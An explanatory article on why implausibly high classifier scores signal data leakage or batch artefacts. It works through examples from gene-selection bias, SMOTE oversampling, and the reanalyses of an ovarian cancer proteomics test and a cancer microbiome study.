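| 1% | 69% | 90% |
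| 5% | 31% | 63% |
| 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 4% | 15% |

The last row is too reassuring. It implies that a high score makes a flaw less likely than it was before anybody saw the score, because the calculation assumes that only 20% of flawed studies score above 0.98 even on an easy task. Leakage rarely lowers a score, so flawed studies of an easy task should score that high at least as often as sound ones. The probability of a flaw would then stay at 30% or rise slightly, and the score would say almost nothing either way. (Surveys of published studies, which a later section covers, give some idea of how common flaws really are.)

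A score should therefore trigger scrutiny when it exceeds what the task allows, and no fixed number can serve for every task. In one of the datasets that Gell and colleagues used, only the most reliable assessments were predicted from brain scans with an R² above 0.05. An R² of 0.5 on that dataset would deserve more suspicion than 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, even though it may look modest to an outsider.

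### Tasks where near-perfect scores are normal

Reading handwritten digits is a good example of an easy task. By 2013 a neural network had reached an error rate of 0.21% on MNIST, or 21 of the 10,000 test images. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 15 wrong labels among those images, so the network was close to the ceiling but had not passed it.

Biology has easy tasks too. In *Whose sample is it anyway?*, Toker, Feng and Pavlidis (2016) inferred the sex of tissue donors from the activity of just three genes. Two are on the Y chromosome, and the third is normally active only in women. Across 4,160 samples from 70 studies, the inferred sex matched the recorded sex for 97% of samples, differed for 2%, and was unclear for 0.8%.

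Toker and colleagues attribute most of these contradictions to mixed-up samples or faulty records. Their best evidence comes from four laboratories that had studied brain tissue from the same group of people. Two of the laboratories had samples that contradicted the record, but these came from different people, whose samples in the other laboratories matched the record. A wrong entry in the shared record would have caused the same contradiction in every laboratory.

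Agreement with all 4,160 records would therefore be more suspicious than 97% agreement. Gene activity contains no trace of a later mix-up of tubes, so a model could match the mislabeled records only if it had some other access to them. Complete agreement is common within a single study, however, since more than half of the 70 studies had no contradictions.

The same task becomes harder with more varied data, so an expected score based only on the biology would be too high. *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data* (Flynn, Chang and Altman, 2021) trained models on human samples from dozens of measurement platforms. The models agreed with the recorded sex for 92% of held-out samples with one type of measurement and 88% with another. The paper estimates that only 2% to 5% of the records are wrong, so most of the disagreement comes from the models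 and the data. Cells grown in the laboratory are a particular problem because they often lose the Y chromosome, and 38% of the samples from male cell lines looked female.

### Why more agreement can mean less certainty

So far, a higher score on a difficult task has only made a flaw more likely. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that more evidence for a claim can even make the claim itself less likely. Its example is a police line-up, in which witnesses try to identify the person who committed a crime. Before anybody testifies, the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty. A witness normally picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But in 1% of cases the line-up is biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, and then each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

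If *n* witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is G/(G + I), where

G = 0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

I = 0.99 × 0.13ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 13 | 52% |

The probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Ten witnesses would almost never agree in a fair line-up, since each has only about an even chance of recognising a guilty person, but they would agree about a third of the time in a biased one. After ten identical answers, bias is therefore the more likely explanation, even though it is rare. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

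The model has an old parallel in Jewish law. Gunn and colleagues describe a court in which 23 judges heard most capital cases, and a defendant went free if all of them voted to convict.

Like the witnesses' agreement, a classifier's correct answers can all come from a single flaw. Unanimity is suspicious only when honest witnesses would often disagree, so the comparison fails if a classifier could really be right nearly every time, as with the genes that show a donor's sex. Suspicious unanimity moves the probability of guilt back towards its starting value of 50%, not towards zero. Similarly, finding a flaw in a biomarker study removes the evidence for the biomarker without showing that the biomarker is useless.

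Data analysts have a much older rule of thumb that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. It is called Twyman's law, after the market researcher Tony Twyman. The reasoning is the same as in the calculation for the difficult diagnosis. If a website's recorded number of users doubles overnight, a fault in the counting software is a more likely explanation than a real doubling, because faults cause jumps that large more often than real changes do.

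### Does this rule punish breakthroughs?

Distrusting unexpectedly high scores would punish the best work if readers rejected every such result, because real breakthroughs also produce them. Of the 67 high-scoring studies of the difficult diagnosis, 7 were sound, and rejecting all 67 would lose them.

Testing the high-scoring studies is a better response. If 90% of sound results and 5% of flawed ones held up on samples from another hospital, about six sound studies and three flawed ones would remain. One successful test would raise the chance that a high-scoring study is sound from 10% to 68%, and a second, independent test would raise it to 97%. The second test would add less if both hospitals shared the original study's flaw, such as handling patients' samples differently from those of healthy people.

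Researchers can also explain why an old limit no longer applies. A new instrument may separate groups that overlapped before, and repeated measurements can show that it is more precise. Gathering this evidence takes time, and patients may wait longer for a test that works, but the delay usually does less harm than treating people based on a false result.

A more serious weakness of the rule is that it misses flawed studies with lower scores. In the invented example, 240 of the 300 flawed studies score 0.98 or less, so the rule doesn't flag them. Leakage that lifts a useless model to 75% can pass for a modest but believable finding. A later section describes an experiment that used a noise ceiling to catch AI agents whose scores were too high.

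Claims that don't rest on a score need a different kind of scrutiny. A correct formal proof in mathematics passes a computer's check at every step, so complete success is no reason for suspicion. Readers still have to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematicians claim in words, and that the checker works. Hardware faults are a much smaller worry. Gunn and colleagues estimate that, over a month, a program for testing prime numbers has about a 3 in 10 trillion chance of a memory error that makes it accept numbers that aren't prime.

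## Experiments that put leakage in on purpose

Researchers can measure how much of a suspicious score comes from a flaw by analysing the same data twice, once correctly and once with a deliberate mistake, and comparing the scores. In some of these experiments the mistake made useless models look near-perfect, while in others it added only a few points to a mediocre score.

### Choosing genes on all the samples

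Around 2001, several groups reported that two or three genes were enough to recognise some cancers with few or no errors. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the datasets behind these claims. One had measurements of 2,000 genes in 40 colon tumours and 22 samples of normal colon tissue. The other had measurements of 7,129 genes in 72 leukaemia samples of two types. Ambroise and McLachlan estimated a classifier's error twice on each dataset. The first time, they chose the genes using all the samples and cross-validated only the later steps. The second time, they chose the genes afresh inside every round of cross-validation.

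| Data | Error with genes chosen on all samples | Error with genes chosen in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 0% | about 5% |
| Colon | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Colon, with shuffled labels | close to 0% | 40% to 45% |

In the most telling test, shown in the last row, Ambroise and McLachlan shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene had any real connection to the labels, and used a selection method that repeatedly discards the least useful genes. When they chose the genes using all samples, the average error was close to zero with 128 genes and still around 10% with only eight. Choosing the genes separately in each cross-validation round raised the error to roughly the level of guessing.

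The colon result with the real labels may also be better than label noise allows. Six of the 62 labels are doubtful. If all six are wrong, a perfect classifier would disagree with them and have an error of 9.7%. The error in the colon result was 6.5%, or only four disagreements.

A random test set doesn't prevent leakage if researchers have already used its samples to choose the genes. In an earlier study of the same data, researchers chose genes using every sample, then split the samples at random 200 times, training on 95% of them and testing on the rest. They reported average errors of 10.7% for colon and 0% for leukaemia with three genes.

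Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003) warned about such errors in gene studies in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*. Simon (2003) describes the team's simulation in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*. Each simulated dataset had 20 profiles of 6,000 random numbers, arbitrarily split into two groups of ten. Testing the classifier on its own training data gave no errors in 98.2% of the datasets. Cross-validation after choosing genes on all 20 profiles still gave no errors in 90.2%. When the team also repeated the choice of genes in each round of cross-validation, the median was 11 errors out of 20. The range was 0 to 20, so even the correct procedure can give a perfect score on noise by luck.

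Simon also cites a real study that used gene activity to predict whether breast cancer would spread. Among the 44 patients who stayed free of disease, the incorrect method misclassified 27% and the correct one 41%. The researchers published both figures, but reported the 41% only in supplementary results on a website.

### How the labels reach the test cases

When researchers rank genes by how well they separate patients from controls, the ranking also uses the labels of future test cases, as it did in the ovarian cancer study. A useless gene reaches the top only if, by chance, its values in this sample are mostly high in patients and mostly low in controls, or the reverse.

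Cross-validation then sets one patient aside, and the model learns from everyone else that high values of this gene mean "patient". The patient left out probably has a high value too, because otherwise the gene would have been less likely to rank at the top. The model then gives the right answer, even though there is no biological basis for it.

The effect can be calculated for noise. With ten patients and ten controls, the ten best of 6,000 independent noise genes typically differ between the groups by about 1.5 standard deviations. A patient's value for one of these genes therefore lies, on average, about 0.75 standard deviations to the patients' side of the midpoint, and that gene alone would classify a left-out person correctly about 77% of the time. Adding up ten genes multiplies the average distance from the midpoint by ten but the random spread by only √10, so the total lies, on average,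 about 2.4 standard deviations on the correct side, which gives an accuracy of 99%.

For two equal groups and a classifier that gives the selected genes equal weight, the same reasoning leads to an approximate formula:

accuracy on pure noise ≈ Φ(z × √(k/N))

Here *N* is the number of samples, *k* is the number of genes kept, and *z* is the average difference between the groups for those genes, in standard errors. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. For 6,000 candidate genes, *z* is about 3.4 if researchers keep the best 10 and 3.0 if they keep the best 50.

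| Samples | False accuracy with the best 10 genes | With the best 50 genes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 40 | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 86% | 98% |
| 400 | 71% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 58% |

The number of samples matters far more than the number of candidates. With 100 samples and 10 genes kept, ten times as many candidates would raise the false accuracy only from 86% to 90%. For the shuffled colon data, the formula gives 87% with eight genes and almost 100% with 128, close to what Ambroise and McLachlan found. The match is partly luck, since real genes are correlated and the study's selection method was more elaborate.

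Choosing the genes again in each round, without the left-out person, keeps that person's data from influencing the choice. The selected genes will usually differ from round to round, and Ambroise and McLachlan warn that the lists may have only a few genes in common with the original choice. Simon explains that the error rate therefore describes the whole procedure, not one particular list. Researchers can still build the final model on all samples.

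### Reporting the best of 124 attempts

Test labels can also influence a result when each analysis is correct. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, tried 124 variants of ten standard classification methods, varying the settings and the method of gene selection. They selected the genes anew in each round of cross-validation. They used the colon data and a prostate dataset with 52 tumours, 50 normal samples and 5,908 genes, and shuffled each dataset's labels 20 times.

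| Error on shuffled labels | Colon | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all variants | 43% | 52% |
| Best of the 124 variants (median over 20 shuffles) | 31% | 41% |
| Always naming the larger group | 35% | 49% |

As in Varma and Simon's experiment, reporting only the best score created the bias. Most of that bias came from switching between methods. Boulesteix and Strobl got the error rate on the colon data down to 34% even when they fixed the number of genes and the way of ranking them.

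Reporting the best variant is a much weaker leak than choosing genes on all samples. An accuracy of 69% on the colon data is only four or five points better than calling every sample a tumour. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* likewise treats searching for genes on the complete dataset as the most severe form of selection bias, and picking the best gene set by its validation score as a milder one.

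Selecting the best variant can also hide the accuracy lost to a small sample. When Boulesteix and Strobl reduced the real colon data to as little as 60% of the samples, the best variant's error stayed at about 12% to 13%. Each variant should do worse with less data, but the scores also vary more, so the best variant, helped by chance, looked as good as before.

### Invented patients

Choosing genes using all samples does little harm when there are few measurements and many cases, but oversampling before the split can produce a near-perfect score even then.

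Studies of preterm birth show how. Electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen can record the electrical activity of the uterus, and a public database holds 300 such recordings. Of these women, 262 gave birth at term and 38 gave birth early. A model that always predicts a birth at term is right 87% of the time, so many researchers balance the groups before training. A popular method called SMOTE invents new cases for the smaller group. It takes a real case *a* and a similar case *b* from the same group, and places a new one at a random point on the line between them:

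new case = a + λ(b − a), with λ between 0 and 1

Balancing the preterm data takes 224 synthetic cases, which then make up about 85% of the preterm births. If researchers split the data into training and test sets after adding these cases, closely related cases end up in both sets, and a model can score well by memorising the training cases.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, first demonstrated the effect of leakage on noise. They generated 10,000 cases with five random measurements each and labelled a random 10% as positive. The AUROC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before splitting the data and 0.48 when they applied it afterwards.

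They then rebuilt 11 preterm studies that they suspected of oversampling too early. These are the six that reported an AUROC for the full set of recordings:

| AUROC in the original study | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
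| 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

When Vandewiele and colleagues split the data before oversampling, no rebuilt study scored above 0.65, even with the best of 19 oversampling methods. They had filled gaps in the published descriptions as optimistically as possible, so missing details are unlikely to explain the drop. The rebuilt versions can't prove what the original teams did, but *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes early oversampling as the most likely cause. One reviewer of Vandewiele and colleagues' paper called the errors quite obvious, yet other reviewers at high-profile journals had let them through.

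Oversampling before the train-test split doesn't always produce a near-perfect score. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) tested this on records of 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company, 27% of whom cancelled their contracts. The most cited study of these data reports 99.01% accuracy at predicting who will leave. Roy trained ten kinds of classifier on 15 random splits. Their accuracy averaged 76.8% when Roy applied SMOTE, an oversampling method, after the split, and 84.0% when he applied it before.

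The rise of seven points understates the leak's effect, because early oversampling also changes the test set, making about half of its customers leavers. Roy's correctly trained models recognised on average 60% of the leavers and 83% of those who stayed. On a test set split evenly between the two groups, their accuracy would be about 71%, so the leak added closer to 13 points.

Roy also measured how many of the invented training cases had at least one parent in the test set. The test set held 20% of customers, so each parent had a 20% chance of being in it, and the expected share was about 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Roy found 36.6%. Giving real leavers more weight instead of inventing new ones caused no inflation, even with the steps in the wrong order.

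None of this explains the 99.01%. Roy didn't rerun that study, which used another classifier and a variant of SMOTE that also deletes cases whose neighbours mostly have the other label. Deleting those cases before the split would remove many of the hardest test cases, but Roy doesn't establish that this happened. The noise ceiling doesn't rule out the result either, because Roy estimated it at 99.7%, based on customers with identical records but different outcomes.

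### Leaks that add only a few points

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) compared five common mistakes under the same conditions, using eight datasets, three kinds of classifier and five random splits. Each of the 600 runs with a mistake had a correct counterpart on the same split.

| Mistake | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, calculated on all the data | +0.024 |
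| Choosing measurements on all the data | +0.019 |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | +0.015 |
| Rescaling measurements with averages from all the data | 0.000 |
| Filling in missing values with medians from all the data | −0.001 |

The mistakes that made almost no difference don't use the labels. Sharma cautions that such mistakes may matter more with other kinds of preparation or with data that change over time.

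The effects varied widely around these averages. In four of the datasets, a correct analysis already had an AUROC above 0.98, so a leak could raise it only slightly. On a survey about extramarital affairs, where a correct analysis scored about 0.70, the mistake with categories raised the AUROC by 0.098.

That leak is also larger when fewer cases share a category. In a category with two members, a test case's own label makes up about half of the average that replaces the category, compared with a fiftieth in a category with 50. In a separate test with one kind of classifier, the leak raised AUROC by 0.059 with two members per category and by 0.006 with 50.

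The effect of leakage also depends on the classifier. Copied test cases raised the scores of random forests, which combine many decision trees, about four times as much as those of logistic regression, a simple linear method. Choosing measurements on all the data had a larger effect on logistic regression. Subtracting a standard amount from a published score therefore can't correct it for leakage.

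Two recent medical studies measured how much leakage raised their own scores. In *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome*, Slalmi, Rabbah and colleagues (2026) tried to detect prostate cancer from microRNAs, small molecules that help to regulate genes. They had 465 urine records and chose 50 of 2,578 microRNAs. Using all the labels to choose them, including those of the held-out records, raised the AUROC from 0.726 to 0.768. The difference was 0.041, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.080.

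If the microRNAs had been independent noise, the formula above would give a false accuracy of 81% and an AUROC of about 0.89. The real leak was probably smaller because many microRNAs rise and fall together, so 50 of them contain much less information than 50 independent ones. A real signal also limits the leak, because the test labels add little when they select microRNAs that would have been selected anyway. In the correct analysis, 27 microRNAs made the list in all five training sets.

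The leak changed the score about as much as splitting the records differently did, since five random splits gave correct scores between 0.681 and 0.726. Even these scores may be too high. The public data don't show whether some records came from the same man, and in nine of the 13 months when the laboratory scanned samples, all the records came from only one of the two groups.

Cangas Caiza (2026), in *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers for predicting mild cognitive impairment*, predicted which people with mild memory and thinking problems would develop Alzheimer's dementia. In an early analysis, using the full dataset to choose spinal fluid proteins raised the AUROC from 0.737 to 0.773. The paper gives no uncertainty interval for this difference, and its final score for the proteins is 0.758, so the estimate of the leak's effect is rough.

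A rise of 0.036 could still change a medical recommendation. In the final comparison, three routine markers in spinal fluid scored 0.747, only 0.011 below an assay that measures about 7,000 proteins. If leakage raised the expensive assay's score by 0.036, the assay could look clearly better when the two are practically equal.

A reader who checked only near-perfect results would question the preterm studies but not an AUROC of 0.77 for prostate cancer or Alzheimer's disease. An ordinary score is therefore no evidence that researchers kept the test labels out of the analysis.

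## Two cancer tests that detected artefacts instead of disease

The mistakes in these experiments all happened during the analysis, and repeating the steps in the right order removed them. A flaw can also enter earlier, while a laboratory measures the samples or a program prepares the data. Training and test cases then share the flaw, so a held-out test set won't reveal it. Two prominent lines of cancer research had this problem, one on proteins in blood and the other on microbes in tumours.

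### A protein test for ovarian cancer

*Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer* (Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues, 2002) reported a blood test for the disease thirteen years before the metabolite test. The team, led by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Cancer Institute, built the test on samples from 50 patients and 50 women without cancer. They then tried it on 116 other samples without telling the operators the diagnoses. The test identified all 50 cancers, including 18 at the earliest stage, and wrongly flagged only three of the 66 other women.

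*Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum* (Baggerly, Morris and Coombes, 2004), a later reanalysis of the data, counts 50 of those 66 women as normal controls, 47 of whom the test called normal. The other 16 had benign conditions such as fibroids or sinusitis, and the test put all of them in a separate category.

The measurements came from a mass spectrometer. An operator puts serum on a metal chip whose coating binds certain proteins, then adds a chemical called the matrix, which absorbs energy from a laser. The laser knocks charged molecules off the chip, an electric field accelerates them down a tube, and a detector records when they arrive. Heavy molecules fly more slowly than light ones with the same charge. For a tube of length *L* and a voltage *V*, the arrival time *t* gives a molecule's mass *m* divided by its charge *z*:

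m/z = constant × V × (t/L)²

Each woman's result is a spectrum, which lists the signal strength at 15,154 values of m/z. Proteins appear as peaks, but the team's search could use any of these values, whether or not there was a peak.

The search was a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on evolution. It started with 1,500 random sets of 5 to 20 m/z values. For each set, the program plotted every training sample as a point, with one coordinate per value, scaled from 0 to 1, and grouped nearby points into clusters. A sample joined a cluster if it lay within 0.1 × √*N* of the centre, where *N* is the number of values in the set. This distance is a tenth of the greatest possible distance between two samples. The program gave each cluster the diagnosis of most of its members and counted how many samples this classified correctly. It then combined parts of the best sets, made a few random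 changes, and repeated the process for 250 generations.

The winning set had five values: 534, 989, 2111, 2251 and 2465. A new sample got the diagnosis of the cluster it fell into, or the label "new cluster" if it fell into none.

The search had about 7 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of five values to choose from, so it is unsurprising that one separated the training samples perfectly. Luck can't explain the result on held-out samples, where the chosen set correctly classified 97 of 100 cancers and normal controls. Petricoin and colleagues had also checked the instrument by running one woman's serum on 100 chips, and the main peaks varied by less than 10%. They acknowledged that the spectra contained electronic and chemical noise but expected the search to exclude it. That is reasonable for random noise, but a disturbance that differs between patients and controls can help a set of values separate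 the two groups, which makes the search more likely to select that set.

### A perfect score from the noise

The team put its spectra online, along with two further datasets.

| Dataset | Samples | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 216 from the published study | Original type of chip, prepared by hand |
| 2 | The same 216 | New type of chip, prepared by hand |
| 3 | 253 new samples (162 cancers, 91 controls) | Same type of chip as dataset 2, prepared by a robot |

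In *A data review and re-assessment of ovarian cancer serum proteomic profiling*, Sorace and Zhan (2003) found that the signals at just two m/z values in dataset 3, about 2.79 and 245.5, could distinguish the cancers from the controls. They concluded that something other than biology differed between the groups. Baggerly and colleagues confirmed that a straight line on a plot of the signals at 2.79 and 245.2 separates all 253 samples without error.

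No protein could produce a signal at an m/z of 2.79. A singly charged particle there would weigh less than three hydrogen atoms, whereas even the lightest of the amino acids that make up proteins weighs about as much as 75 hydrogen atoms. Because m/z grows with the square of the arrival time, 2.79 is among the first 200 or so of the 15,154 readings, when the detector may not yet be recording stably. The value of 245.2 lies in a region where particles of the matrix interfere with the signal. Chance does not explain the separation either, because Cover's formula gives it a probability below one in 10⁶⁰, even after allowing for the 115 million pairs of values that somebody could have tried.

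Baggerly and colleagues then checked whether patterns carried over from one dataset to another. The original team's five published values for dataset 2 did not separate cancers from controls at all in dataset 3. The signal at 435.46 was enough to classify 238 of the 253 samples in dataset 3 but didn't separate the groups in dataset 2. The two sets of spectra were misaligned by more than 1%, although the instrument was supposed to be accurate to 0.1%. Shifting the spectra into alignment didn't make the patterns carry over.

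The reanalysis also uncovered a change of procedure in the middle of dataset 1. The spectra of the 16 women with benign disease looked quite unlike the other 200 and very much like the spectra in dataset 2, as if the laboratory had switched to the new type of chip. Somebody might simply have uploaded the wrong files, but the numbers didn't match those in dataset 2. So when the test put these women in a category of their own, it had probably detected a change in the laboratory. (Their samples had also come from a different clinic.)

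The evidence against the headline result, 50 cancers out of 50, is less direct. The team had subtracted the background signal from the online version of dataset 1. This step can't be undone, so Baggerly and colleagues could not reproduce the published classification or establish what the five original values had measured. They wrote that they would probably have supported publishing dataset 1. Their strongest evidence of an artefact concerns dataset 3, which the same programme produced later.

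### Why a random split missed it

A simple model shows how a batch effect can produce a perfect score. Suppose a laboratory processes its samples in two batches, and write each measurement as

measurement = a × disease + b × batch + noise

Here *disease* is 1 for patients and 0 for controls, and *batch* is 1 for one batch and 0 for the other. The number *a* is the effect of the disease and *b* the effect of the handling. If all patients are in batch 1 and all controls in batch 0, the two variables are identical, and the formula becomes

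measurement = (a + b) × disease + noise

Nobody can work out *a* from such data, however many samples there are. Splitting the samples at random doesn't help, because diagnosis and batch are just as closely linked in the test half as in the training half. A model that has learned only *b* therefore passes the test.

The effect of the handling can be too small to notice in any one measurement. Combining 250 independent measurements that each differ by only 0.3 standard deviations can produce the gap of about 4.7 standard deviations needed for 99% accuracy, since 0.3 × √250 is about 4.7. An instrument that records thousands of values gives an algorithm many small shifts to combine.

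A batch artefact can produce a near-perfect score only if diagnosis and batch match almost completely. A model that detects only the batch scores 100% if the two match for every sample, 90% if they match for nine in ten, and around 50% if the laboratory assigns samples to batches at random. The main dispute was therefore about the order in which the laboratory had run its samples.

### The dispute over randomisation

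The original team published a reply in 2004, and Baggerly, Coombes and Morris answer it point by point in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* (2007). The team said it had placed cases and controls at random on the same chips, which would rule out a handling effect. It suggested that the lowest masses might contain unexplored biology, and it called the wider conclusions about bias "scientifically unfounded". It also wanted the scientists who produce such data to have a larger role when others publish analyses of the data.

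By December 2004 the team's own website contradicted the claim of randomisation, saying that the samples in dataset 3 "were not randomized so that we could evaluate the effect of robotic automation". The 2002 paper had also described patients and controls as mixed on the same chips, yet the laboratory had clearly treated some samples in dataset 1 differently.

Another group had chosen 18 m/z values using dataset 2 and reported that they separated dataset 3 perfectly, which looked like a successful external validation. But Baggerly and colleagues found that 18 values picked at random could do almost as well, because dataset 3 was so easy to separate. MDedge's *Controversy Erupts Over Proteomics Studies*, a 2005 news report, puts the success rate of the random values at up to 56%, depending on signal strength. Baggerly and colleagues also found that 13 of the 18 chosen values changed direction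 in dataset 3, so that a signal that had been stronger in patients was now stronger in controls, or the reverse. A biological marker of cancer should not change direction from one group of women to the next. If the directions had been set by chance, about nine would have stayed the same, but only five did.

A later dataset from a more precise instrument had the same weakness. The team reported 100% sensitivity and specificity, but the laboratory had run all the controls before all the cancers, and the instrument had broken down partway through, mostly affecting the later samples. The team replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise that experiment. Even so, there is no way to tell whether a difference between the groups came from the disease or from when the samples were run.

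Liotta, Lowenthal and colleagues (2005) warned in *Importance of Communication Between Producers and Consumers of Publicly Available Experimental Data* that outsiders may draw wrong conclusions from data if they don't talk to the people who produced it. According to MDedge, members of the team also said they had deliberately changed the machines and methods between datasets, so they expected the spectra to differ. This is a fair explanation for why the pattern from dataset 2 failed on dataset 3, but it doesn't explain the signal at 2.79, which separated patients from controls within a single dataset. A screening test would also have to keep working when a hospital replaces its equipment.

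Correlogic Systems, the company behind the search software, was meanwhile developing a commercial test called OvaCheck. Its chief executive, Peter Levine, who co-wrote the 2002 paper, dismissed the dispute as "purely academic" and described the original study as a proof of concept. In 2005 the company was still negotiating with the FDA, which had decided that the software was a medical device and needed review before sale. Baggerly said in an interview that "these data sets can't be used to say this approach works," but he didn't rule out that blood proteins could reveal ovarian cancer.

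### Microbes in 33 kinds of cancer

The second case involved far more samples. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for traces of bacteria and viruses in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of genetic data from patients with 33 types of cancer. They reported characteristic microbes for most major types, in both tumours and patients' blood. In a separate experiment on blood plasma, they could tell 69 healthy people from 100 patients with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma. They had tried to remove contamination, and their strictest filter discarded up to 92.3% of the sequence data.

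*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes the main dataset as counts for 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in 17,625 samples. Most of the models trained on it were 95% to 100% accurate. High accuracy is weak evidence here because each cancer type makes up only about 3% of the samples on average, so a model that never identified a particular type would still be about 97% accurate. But the models also seemed to detect most of the tumours they were trained to identify.

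Gihawi and colleagues became suspicious because some of the models relied on genera that nobody had reported in humans, including ones from the ocean, plants and extreme environments. The most important genus for recognising adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, was Hepandensovirus. Steven Salzberg, who led the reanalysis, told Retraction Watch that this is a shrimp virus.

An odd genus doesn't prove an error, so the group downloaded the sequence data for 1,255 of the original samples from three types of cancer.

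### Human DNA counted as bacteria

A sequencing machine produces millions of short stretches of DNA, called reads. Nearly all reads from a tumour are human. Poore and colleagues took the reads that earlier software had failed to match to the human genome and compared them with a database of nearly 60,000 microbial genomes. Gihawi and colleagues found that these leftover reads still included an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample. The database lacked the human genome but included many unfinished bacterial genomes, some of which contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. A human read that matched one of these stretches was counted as bacterial.

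The effect on the counts was enormous. These are averages per sample for the three most abundant genera in bladder cancer:

| Genus | Reads in the original study | Reads in the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Streptococcus | 560,000 | 36 |
| Mycobacterium | 411,000 | 6 |
| Staphylococcus | 241,000 | 266 |

To confirm the cause, Gihawi and colleagues reproduced the mistake with data from one bladder tumour. They compared its leftover reads with every Streptococcus genome that was public in 2016, when the original team had built its database, and got more than 1.4 million matches. When they checked the matching reads against the human genome, 98% were human. Adding the human genome to the database cut the Streptococcus matches to 10,792, and a database with only finished bacterial genomes produced just one match.

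These false counts could help to tell cancers apart if some types of cancer had more leftover human reads than others, for example because laboratories had processed them at different times or with different versions of the human genome. The other error that Gihawi and colleagues found created a difference between cancers directly.

### A label hidden in empty data

Several centres had sequenced the samples, so Poore and colleagues normalised the counts to remove batch effects and trained their models on the adjusted values. In the raw data, Hepandensovirus is useless for diagnosis because only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads, and it had just two. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical tumours had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and hardly any other samples had a value that low.

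| | Adrenocortical tumours (79) | All other samples (17,546) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count of zero | 79 | 17,545 |
| Normalised value of 3.078874655 or less | 71 | 77 |

A model can exploit this with a single rule that labels a sample adrenocortical carcinoma if its value is 3.078874655 or less. The rule has a sensitivity of 90% (71/79) and a specificity of 99.6% (17,469/17,546). For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of these two figures, which is 0.95 here. The raw counts give an AUROC of 0.50. Of the 148 samples the rule labels adrenocortical carcinoma, 48% are labelled correctly, compared with 0.4% for random guesses. The rule uses values for a virus that sequencing had not detected in any of these tumours.

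Normalisation can legitimately turn equal counts into different values, because it adjusts for factors such as how much DNA a centre sequenced in each sample. But it should not give samples with zero reads different values depending on the disease. Gihawi and colleagues found similar patterns elsewhere. For example, none of the 906 samples from patients with head and neck cancer had any reads of the virus Mulikevirus, yet after normalisation nearly all the tumours had higher values than the normal tissue.

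They then tested whether these patterns alone could make a classifier appear accurate. They selected 170 rare genera and 16,567 samples in which every raw count was zero. Normalised values were available for 66 of the genera. They kept the 12,803 samples from primary tumours and ran the original team's code on the normalised values. Because the raw counts were all identical, a classifier should have done no better than chance. Instead, the 32 models had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of them had an AUROC at least as high as that of the published model for the same cancer.

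This negative control is the most convincing part of the reanalysis, because it doesn't depend on which microbes are plausible or which database is best. It shows that the normalised values alone could produce scores like the published ones, though not exactly how information about cancer type got into those values. Gihawi and colleagues say they don't know where the procedure went wrong. In a reader's comment on the Retraction Watch article, Aaron Thomason says that the original code had marked 191 nearly empty microbes for removal, but that 58 of them, including Hepandensovirus, stayed in the data and may have distorted the calculation.

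### The authors' defence and the retraction

The original team defended its findings in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the normalisation program never received the cancer types. They also compared raw and normalised data within single sequencing centres and found that models trained on either scored about the same and relied on similar genera.

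Even when the cancer types are withheld from the correction, it can still add information about them to the data. If most samples of some cancer came from one centre, correcting for that centre also marks the cancer. Comparing samples within a single centre wouldn't reveal this mark, because it only helps identify the cancer when samples from several centres are combined. The team also shuffled the labels and saw the scores fall, but this doesn't rule out an artefact, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to an artefact as well as to disease.

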